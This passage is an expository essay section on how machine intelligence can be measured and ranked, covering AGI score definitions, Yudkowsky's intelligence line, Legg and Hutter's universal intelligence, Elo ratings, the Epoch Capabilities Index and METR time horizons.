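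*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses human tests to look for such gaps. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. The tests cover ten areas based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total score of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

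*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) supports the clearly specified standard, under which a system with such gaps doesn't qualify as AGI. At scores below 100 percent, however, strong areas can make up for weak ones. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system can earn points in other areas while remembering nothing between sessions, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent.

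The AGI score also can't measure ability above that of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so a later model that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would get the same score. A machine that far surpassed every human in nine areas but couldn't store new memories would score 90 percent, below the well-educated adult's 100 percent. If it then gained an ordinary human memory, it would reach 100 percent and stay there however much it improved.

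## Whether animals, people and machines can be ranked on one line

People often picture intelligence as a line, with mice near one end, humans further along and a future machine far beyond them. Anyone who draws this line has to choose the order and the distances, even though it seems to avoid the problems with human tests because it doesn't require IQ scores.

### Yudkowsky's line

The best-known version comes from the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. In everyday life we compare people only with other people, so the scale seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky's line starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, well apart, followed by the village idiot and Einstein, almost touching. All four are near the left end, and he would put something like a planet-sized computer far to the right.

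Yudkowsky bases the distances on brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences between them, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right. They agreed on the order and disagreed only about the distances, which have no meaning on an ordinal scale.

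Similar designs can also perform very differently. *The range of human intelligence*, by the AI research project AI Impacts, notes that the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies are nearly identical in design. A brain-dead person's brain often has much the same structure as a healthy one.

AI Impacts is more interested in another kind of distance, the difficulty of building a machine that reaches each level. Forecasts depend on this difficulty. If a machine at Einstein's level is only slightly harder to build than one at the village idiot's, AI should get from one level to the other almost at once.

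### How long machines took to cross the human range

Games are the best place to check, because programs have played them at every level from beginner to champion. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2015) pointed out in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players. Later work at AI Impacts lengthened that estimate and added other cases.

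| Task | Start of the range | End of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Superhuman, 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Superhuman, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | about 21 |
| Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

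Some of these dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) counts 1994 as the superhuman date because the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, who then withdrew because of illness. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) found little reliable data on early programs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) tracks progress only up to high professional level. The photograph case (AI Impacts, 2020) is the only quick crossing in the table and the only case that isn't a game.

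Chess has the most useful numbers because players have Elo ratings, calculated from wins, draws and losses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a program at the level of a beginner, about 800, in 1957. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest human rating as of 2020, which was 2882. By July 2020 the best program had 3558. Programs gained about 43 points a year over the 49 years they took to cross the human range, and about 47 a year after that, so they did not slow down at the top of it.

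Years are an imperfect measure of difficulty because they also depend on how fast computers improved and how many people worked on the problem. Still, this evidence does little to support the idea that the step from a weak human player to a champion is tiny. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from "village idiot" to "Einstein", though he still considers that period a small part of AI's history.

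### Alexander's four explanations

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's picture convincing until he saw Grace's data. In 2017 he tried to reconcile the two in a Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*.

Grace attributes people's differences in ability to harmful mutations. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people will differ however hard the brain was to evolve. Similarly, a machine can be hard to design and still work worse when a random part breaks. Alexander accepts that mutations could explain why people differ, but he doesn't think they explain how those differences could be large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

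Alexander also considers that brains may be badly suited to chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is terribly slow. A weak chess player might be using his brain in the same roundabout way, while a master has found more direct access to it. But driving depends on seeing objects and moving among them, which brains evolved to do, and Alexander had the impression that the self-driving cars of 2017 were also stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

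Those cars had faster reflexes than any human driver but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. So machines may spend decades "at human level" only because their superhuman and subhuman skills average out to that level. Alexander thinks this happens, but he is surprised that the average falls within the human range so often. One of his readers suggested, about a related puzzle, that people mostly arrange contests with machines where both sides have a chance, and this may be part of the reason here too.

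The last possibility is that Hofstadter was right and humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are huge. Alexander illustrates this with a "zoological IQ" of 10 for a mouse, 20 for a chimpanzee, 50 for the village idiot, 100 for an average person and 200 for Einstein. An AI that improved by the same number of points every year would spend most of its time in the human range, as the chess programs did. Alexander thinks this fits the data very well, though he has trouble believing it.

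But the fit depends on whether one compares gaps by subtraction or by division. The gap from mouse to chimpanzee is 10 points and the gap from the average person to Einstein is 100, so the second is ten times as large, but the two are equal when counted in doublings. Alexander had the same problem with the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger by subtraction (5 against 2), but the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by division (a factor of five against three). He didn't know which method to use, and the choice can't be settled by facts about brain sizes.

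### Kelly's objection

Others think the order is as doubtful as the distances. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for WIRED, technology writer Kelly (2017) compares the line of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish lead to reptiles, reptiles to mammals and mammals to us. Biologists have given up that ladder because every living species has been evolving for equally long. Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a gorilla, a parrot and a squirrel. We have no evidence that a correct order exists. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than we are at most other things.

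Kelly concludes from this that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also predicts that no single machine will ever outperform us at everything we do, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose tool can't match specialized ones.

Kelly's prediction that no machine will be better than us at everything is hard to reconcile with his conclusion, because he couldn't make that prediction if nobody could say what it means. His argument from trade-offs is also weaker than it looks. A general machine may well lose to specialized machines and still surpass humans, just as a phone's calculator is much slower than a supercomputer but far faster than any person.

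### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, make a more careful case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which builds on a critique by the philosopher Susan Schneider. They define the linear model of intelligence as the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent. The assumption is about ranking, not speed, but people who expect AI's intelligence to grow exponentially also need it, because they need a single scale on which to plot that growth.

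Anyone building such a scale has to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts, measure a system on all of them and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. The choice of model matters less among people, because those who do well on one type of task tend to do well on others, but a mind with a different design need not follow that pattern.

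On one definition, intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and there are countless possible goals and environments. Humans can't detect electric fields in water, dodge balls while hovering in place or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. We don't usually count these as failures of intelligence, but we might if we chose the tasks to suit the abilities of dolphins or computers.

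Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any human would make, without first passing through a humanlike stage. Schneider adds that even chatbots whose weaknesses had all been fixed would have to be "dumbed down" in some respects to match a normal person.

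The blog post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* (Expertium, 2025) gives an example of the pattern. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could program and write in dozens of languages, but when the blogger asked it for a text of exactly 269 words, it wrote 401. A reader tried the request on another company's model, which got it right, so this particular weakness did not last.

### What a single failure or success shows

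Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw a lesson for testing from image-recognition programs, which reliably misidentify pictures that researchers have altered too slightly for people to notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that these programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs never understood what they were looking at, but humans have similar blind spots, and nobody concludes from optical illusions that we lack general intelligence.

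So it seems we can't infer from one bizarre mistake that a system has little general intelligence, or from an IQ test that it has a lot. The mistake still matters to anyone who wants to use the system for that task. And if testers keep finding failures in many unrelated areas, they have evidence against broad ability.

### Rankings that need no weights

The objection from Model X and Model Y doesn't affect every comparison, because some turn out the same way whatever weights are used. Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to making this point when they say that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric".

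One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Take two minds with scores a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄ on four tasks, and weights w₁ to w₄, all positive. The difference between their weighted totals is

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + w₃(a₃ − b₃) + w₄(a₄ − b₄).

If the first mind dominates the second, no term is negative and at least one is positive, so the first mind's total is higher. Changing the weights can change the size of its lead but can't reverse it.

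Here are made-up results for three AI systems and a person, as percentages of problems solved:

| Task | Person | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 40 | 90 | 60 | 99 |
| Diagnosing illnesses | 60 | 70 | 95 | 20 |
| Translating | 50 | 80 | 75 | 95 |
| Planning a project | 70 | 75 | 85 | 10 |

System A beats the person on all four tasks, and so does System B. Both dominate the person, and anyone who accepts the list of tasks has to rank them above her. But A is better than B at theorems and translation, while B is better at diagnosis and planning. System C is a savant, far ahead of the person on two tasks and far behind on the other two. These are the weighted averages, rounded:

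| Weighting | Person | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equal | 55 | 79 | 79 | 56 |
| Theorems count double | 52 | 81 | 75 | 65 |
| Diagnosis counts double | 56 | 77 | 82 | 49 |

A and B tie if all tasks count equally, but counting one task double can put either ahead. C ranks above the person under some weightings and below her under others. The only ordering that holds under every weighting is that A and B rank above the person.

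Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the result also depends on the scale. If we convert each percentage to log-odds, as in the Rasch model, and then average the four tasks equally, the tie disappears and B leads by 1.55 to 1.38. Dominance still holds after this change too, because it depends only on the order of the scores on each task.

A and B rank above the person under any rule that gives a higher score to a mind that does better on every task, even if the rule isn't a weighted average. For example, if each mind is scored by its weakest skill, the person scores 40, A scores 70, B scores 60 and C scores 10.

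### Bostrom's definition and "virtually all"

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would dominate every human by a large margin. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is slightly weaker because it requires this only in "virtually all domains of interest". Under either definition, a machine can be more capable than humans without its intelligence being given a number. Kelly thinks no machine will get that far, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect humans to keep some strengths as long as our design differs from AI's. Those are predictions about what will be built, and both could be wrong.

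Bostrom had good reason not to require a machine to beat people in every domain. Suppose a machine has a 99 percent chance of beating people on any given task, and the tasks are independent. It would win all of 100 tasks about 37 percent of the time, but all of 1,000 tasks only about once in 23,000 tries. A long enough list will almost always include a task where the machine doesn't win. Humans don't beat squirrels at everything either, since squirrels are better at remembering where acorns are buried, but few people would hesitate to rank humans as more intelligent.

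If exceptions are allowed, the ranking again depends on how the domains are weighted, though the choice of weights often doesn't change the result. If a machine beats people in 17 of 20 domains and loses in the other three, always by the same margin, a person's total is higher only when those three domains carry more than half the weight. With equal weights, they carry 15 percent. Most weightings therefore rank the machine above us, but someone who cares mainly about those three domains could reasonably disagree.

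When a machine outperforms humans in most domains, the kind of exception can matter more than the number of exceptions. Almost everyone would still call the machine a superintelligence if it were worse than us only at recognizing smells. But if it couldn't remember anything from one day to the next, it could do badly at every long project, and it would then be unlikely to keep its lead in the other domains.

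The count depends on how domains are divided. Mathematics could be one domain or fifty. Splitting the areas where machines are strong into more domains makes the areas where they trail people look rarer, and splitting people's strong areas makes them look more common. Bostrom's phrase "of interest" limits the list to domains that someone cares about, but doesn't specify whose interests count.

Dominance doesn't show that a machine "greatly exceeds" us, because a machine that solved one more problem than we do on every task would dominate us as fully as one that solved them all. In a single domain, "greatly exceeds" can have a clear meaning. Taken at face value, chess ratings predict that a program rated 3558 will take about 98 percent of the points against an opponent rated 2882. No comparable figure exists for all domains together, because combining them would again require weights.

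## Measures of ability that do not use a human norm

Chess ratings reach far above the best human player's, so a measure of ability can extend beyond the human range. Three other measures score AI systems without ranking them against a human norm group. One adds up an agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate, another combines results from many benchmarks, and a third uses the length of the tasks an AI model can complete.

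### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter argued that machines need an absolute measure of intelligence, and proposed one in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and numerical rewards. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

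In one of their examples, the environment repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Chess can be described the same way, with a reward for winning.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

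Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on this principle too. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5. Someone who answers 58 gets no credit, because the rule behind 10 is simpler.

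*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights given to the environments matter a great deal. Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward or climb up for a larger one later. The third is chess. Suppose also that their shortest programs are 2, 4 and 7 bits long, though real ones would be much longer. The rewards are made up.

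| Agent | Alternating (weight 1/4) | Slide (weight 1/16) | Chess (weight 1/128) | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.276 |
| Chess program | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.039 |
| Perfect agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.320 |

The learner's total is 0.9/4 + 0.8/16 + 0.1/128. The chess program scores much lower, as Legg and Hutter intended. They rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

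Universal intelligence has no human ceiling, but the scores of very capable agents lie close together. The perfect agent scores only 16 percent more than the simple learner, although the learner is hopeless at chess. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A single environment of 100 bits has a weight of about 10^−30. Describing the task of running a laboratory would presumably take a program much longer than 100 bits, so a machine could be far better at it than any human and gain almost nothing in universal intelligence.

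The survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes one way to give such tasks more weight. Testers could measure an environment's complexity relative to some background knowledge, such as Wikipedia. An environment that contains cities or chemicals would then need a shorter program, because the program could refer to facts in that knowledge. But the testers would have to choose the background knowledge.

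### Why nobody can calculate it exactly

Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable. Proving that a 500-bit program is the shortest one that produces some environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that do. A researcher can find a short program for an environment but usually can't prove that no shorter one exists.

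Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe a version of the measure that computers can run. They generate random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, use each program as an environment for the agent and average its rewards. They don't need to weight the environments, because each additional bit in a program halves the chance of generating it. They discard the roughly 10 percent of programs that take more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. In half of the environments they reverse the sign of the rewards, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.

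A random generator will almost never produce anything as complicated as chess. If two agents both handle nearly all of the short programs, testers would need an enormous sample to tell them apart.

### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

The length of a program also depends on the language. Chess takes very few bits in a language that has a built-in command for it. Computer scientists call the idealized computer that runs the programs the "reference machine". Switching to another reference machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, and for some pairs of machines the translating program is far longer than 20 bits.

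In the example, suppose another reference machine needs 2 bits for chess and 7 for the alternating game. The chess program's score rises from 0.039 to 0.257 and the learner's falls from 0.276 to 0.082, so their ranking reverses even though their abilities have not changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that changing the reference machine can move an agent's score from the highest possible to almost 0. The agent is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI is purely theoretical, because it isn't computable, but it has the highest possible universal intelligence if it uses the same reference machine as the test. Leike and Hutter construct a different reference machine for the test, one that gives nearly all the weight to a single environment in which the first action decides everything. AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever,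 and any other leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while an agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1.

Leike and Hutter also prove that for any program a computer can run, even one that always does nothing, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest score. They conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter call these reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find the simplest machines by calculating how easily they simulate one another, and proved that this method cannot identify them. Testers could require that programs for the reference machine have a short translation to and from some ordinary computer, but they would still have to decide which computer counts as ordinary.

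*Universal Intelligence* is more optimistic about highly intelligent machines, predicting that switching between simple reference machines would affect them only slightly. Legg and Veness also expect an agent as powerful as AIXI to score high on any reference machine, provided it can practise on sample environments first. This may be right, but two high-scoring agents could still swap ranks after a minor change because their scores would be so close.

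Dominance, which can rank some minds without weights, doesn't help either. Leike and Hutter show that no agent dominates another if the list of tasks contains all computable environments. If two agents act differently in some situation, one environment leads to that situation and then rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, while another does the reverse, so each agent outperforms the other in at least one environment. Dominance is useful only if someone first excludes environments like these.

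### The same test for people and a simple program

*Universal Intelligence* raises the possibility that people would not score very high compared with some learning programs, since much of the human brain specializes in processing information from the senses. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified test of this kind to a program and to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation and updates the estimates after every step.

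Each test had seven exercises, on maps of three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the map in a repeating pattern. The test-taker could move once per turn, gaining reward for landing on the same cell as Good and losing reward for landing on Evil's. Nobody told the test-takers which character was which, or that the pattern repeated. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and the program got the same information as text. Test-takers had 20 moves on the smallest map and 80 on the largest.

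A random player would average 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. The people averaged 0.237 and the Q-learning program 0.259, and the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was small, but the published statistics imply that any true lead people have on this test is unlikely to be more than about 0.05. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that something was wrong with the test.

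Some details favoured the program. The researchers tried 400 combinations of settings for it and used the best one. In his master's thesis about the experiment, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) adds that most participants didn't understand how the exercises worked until about halfway through. They also found the patterns hard to memorize and the coloured cells distracting. In an earlier trial on one eight-cell map, a program that just moved to Good's cell whenever it could averaged about 0.5, twice the human average in the experiment. Clearer instructions might therefore have raised the human average considerably.

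Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mainly blame the choice of environments. Simple programs rarely produce environments in which it helps to use what one learned in the previous exercise or to cooperate. People are good at both but could not show it on this test.

In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) later wrote that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". They prefer an adaptive test, which starts with very simple environments and makes them more complex and faster as long as the test-taker succeeds. The score is the complexity and speed the test-taker can handle, instead of an average over mostly easy environments. An adaptive test has no fixed ceiling, so it would suit very capable machines better if testers can keep generating harder environments that reward intelligence.

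### Elo ratings

The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess needs no test items at all, because opponents take their place. If player A has a rating of R_A and player B a rating of R_B, A's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. The rating model is the Rasch model with an opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty.

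| Rating lead | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

After each game, players gain points if they did better than expected and lose points if they did worse. Suppose a player rated 2800 beats one rated 2900. The winner's expected score was 0.36 and a win counts as 1, so the difference is 0.64. The international chess federation multiplies this difference by 10 for top players, so the winner would gain 6.4 points under its rules.

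Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, and the zero is as arbitrary as on the IQ scale. A player rated 3000 is therefore not twice as good as one rated 1500. The 400 in the formula is also a convention. It makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of ten to one.

The best chess programs rarely play serious games against people. They get their ratings by playing thousands of games against other programs, including weaker ones whose level is closer to ours. Suppose a human champion has a rating of 2800 and three programs have ratings of 2900, 3200 and 3500. The first program should take 64 percent of the points against the champion, the second 85 percent against the first, and the third 85 percent against the second. These shares correspond to odds of 1.78, 5.62 and 5.62 to 1, which multiply to about 56 to 1. The third program should therefore take about 98 percent of the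 points against the champion, even if the two never play each other.

This prediction assumes that results between programs are a good guide to results against people. Testers usually keep separate rating lists for programs and people, and few recent games connect the two. The gaps between programs are therefore much better established than the gap between programs and people.

Ratings can keep rising above the human level as long as some programs beat others, but the game may limit how far they can rise. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly, and the best programs already draw most of their games from the normal starting position. Organizers often make them start from unbalanced positions so that fewer games are drawn. If a perfect player scored only 60 percent of the points against today's best program, it would be rated only about 70 points higher, however much better it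 understood chess.

Elo ratings also rely on players fitting into one order, which they don't always do. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit a blind spot in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, but human amateurs could beat it. KataGo beats those amateurs, so no three ratings can predict all three results.

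A chess rating measures only skill at chess. A program rated 3500 may be unable to play draughts or add two numbers. But researchers can calculate ratings for other contests too. Legg and Hutter describe a proposal to compare AI systems in pairs on a broad range of tasks, which they consider incomplete because it doesn't specify which tasks to include or how important each one is.

Some leaderboards rate chatbots by having people vote on which of two answers is better. These ratings depend on the voters' judgement, whereas the winner of a chess game is determined by rules. If two chatbots give different proofs and voters can't tell which proof is correct, their votes can't show which chatbot is better at mathematics.

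### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines AI models' results on many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Old models fail nearly everything on the newest benchmarks, and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones, so comparing an old model directly with a new one is often uninformative. The index links the two kinds of benchmark through models in between, which get useful scores on both.

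Epoch estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, using a formula from the same family as the Rasch model:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

The slope describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Here are made-up results for three models on two benchmarks that both have a slope of 1:

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
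|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 1% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% |
| New | 98% | 60% |

On the easier benchmark, the step from 20 to 80 percent is a difference of 2.8 in log-odds, and on the harder one, the step from 10 to 60 percent is a difference of 2.6. The new model is therefore 5.4 units more capable than the old one. The scores of 1 and 98 percent would be poor evidence on their own, because a lucky guess or one badly worded question could change their log-odds a lot.

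The formula would predict the same scores if Epoch added a constant to every capability and difficulty, or used a larger unit and adjusted the slopes. Epoch therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. An index of 150 is unrelated to an IQ of 150, even though the numbers look like IQs.

The middle column of this table gives the best models' scores from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The last column shows what the scores would be if Epoch had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0 and GPT-5 to 100.

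| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | With the other two fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | −21 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.3 | 62 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 167 | 185 |

Astra's index is 33 percent higher than GPT-4's, but this percentage means nothing, since GPT-4's score in the last column is negative. With either numbering, Astra's lead over GPT-5 is 85 percent of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As with Rasch units, though, this comparison depends on using log-odds. The values can also shift slightly when Epoch adds new results. For example, o1's score rose from 142.3 in one edition of the index to 142.7 in a later one.

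The index is not capped at human performance. It can keep rising as long as the best models pass part of some benchmark and fail the rest. Once a model gets everything right on every benchmark, the results set only a lower limit on its capability. Errors in the answer key can hide progress before that point. If 2 percent of the listed answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 98 percent, and a model that scores 99 percent has probably copied some of the mistakes.

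Like an IQ total, the index can hide an uneven profile, so a system that is excellent on some benchmarks and useless on others could get a middling score. Benchmark designers also tend to choose questions whose answers are easy to mark, so the index covers little of the work that people do with colleagues or over several months.

### METR's time horizon

The research organization METR measures how long a task can be before an AI model becomes likely to fail. Its tasks are mostly in software, including programming, machine learning and computer security. People with the relevant skills do the tasks first, and METR records how long they take or, for some tasks, estimates it. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve to the results:

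P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length))).

The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 would complete about 77 percent of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of 16-hour tasks. It would reach 80 percent success only on tasks that take a person about 48 minutes or less.

The hours refer to how long people take, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, METR made a correction that lowers recent models' values by up to 20 percent.

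Hours form a ratio scale, so one can say that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was about 90 times as long as GPT-4's, but this doesn't make it 90 times as intelligent. A person who can finish a year-long project isn't 2,000 times as intelligent as someone who can finish only one-hour tasks. The longer project may require planning and memory that the shorter one doesn't, but it may also just have more steps.

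METR doesn't rank models in a norm group, but it still measures them by how long tasks take people. If programmers got better tools and did every task in half the time, each model's time horizon would halve even though the models hadn't changed.

The most capable models have already reached the limit of what METR can reliably measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June it published figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but said they were not robust. In early September its page still had no reliable measurement above 16 hours.

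The formula shows why such measurements are unreliable. Suppose a model completes 70 percent of the longest tasks in the set, which take people 16 hours. Its horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but how much longer depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.6 the horizon is about 43 hours, and with a slope of 0.3 it is about 113. Testers would need longer tasks to find out which is right, and they would have to pay skilled people to work on each one for days or weeks.

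We can't measure how long a task takes people if no person can do it, even if we pay them to try. When people have done a task only once, the time is hard to define. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but Andrew Wiles, who proved it, worked on it for about seven. Counting only his seven years gives a much smaller figure than counting all the hours that everyone spent on the problem. For a conjecture that nobody has proved, we don't know whether a proof would take people ten years or whether they could never find one.

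Testers could extend the scale by including tasks done by teams, and designing a new aircraft might then count as thousands of years of work. But hours of teamwork and hours of individual work aren't interchangeable. A thousand people who each spend an hour on a hard theorem will probably get less far than one good mathematician who spends 1,000 hours on it. And if a model never fails on any task that people can do, its time horizon is no longer finite, and every such model would get the same result.

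### Ranking two superintelligences

An Elo rating would be the easiest way to rank two machines that are both better than every human at everything we can test, because each machine would make the contest difficult for the other and people would only have to write the rules. The game must be hard enough that neither machine plays it perfectly. If the machines drew every game of chess, testers could invent a game with a larger board. A machine that wins 55 percent of its games would need to play about 400 before its lead is clearly more than luck.

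Benchmarks could rank the two machines if people could check answers they couldn't have found themselves. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a machine to recover them from the product. The problem gets harder as the numbers get longer, but checking the answer takes only one multiplication. A computer can also check a proof written in a formal language, even if no human could have come up with it. Testers have no such check for a long-term economic plan or a new theory of history.

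Putting both machines on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be harder than ranking them. If both machines solved every problem that any earlier model could solve, and differed only on problems that every earlier model failed, no results would connect them to the rest of the scale. We might learn that one is well ahead of the other, but not how far either is above GPT-6 Astra. Testers would need models of intermediate ability, which may not exist if the first superintelligence is far more capable than its predecessors.

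Universal intelligence can rank any two agents in principle, but only after people agree on a reference machine. They would have to agree before the results are known, or supporters of each superintelligence could choose a machine that ranks theirs first. They would also need a practical version of the measure, with environments that at least one of the two finds hard. The adaptive test could provide such environments, but its designers would still decide what kinds it generates.

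METR's time horizon can't rank the two machines, because both can do every task that has a human completion time. Testers could instead measure each task by how many computing steps an older AI model needs to finish it. They would have to count steps rather than time because time depends on the model's hardware. This would work only for tasks the older model can finish.

If one machine won most of the games and the other proved more theorems, people would still have to decide which matters more.

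## What the average intelligence of people and machines together would mean

Test makers set the average score of each new norm group to 100, so a graph of the world's average IQ would stay flat even if machines joined the group.

Suppose a publisher ranked eight billion people together with eight billion copies of a machine that outscores every person, and converted the ranks into IQs in the usual way. The copies would tie for the top half of the ranking, whose middle is the 75th percentile, so each would get an IQ of 110. A person of average ability would drop from the 50th percentile to the 25th and score 90. The most able person alive would score only 100, although nobody's answers had become worse. The overall average would still be close to 100. If engineers then made the machines much better, every score would stay the same.

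### How old norms reveal a rise

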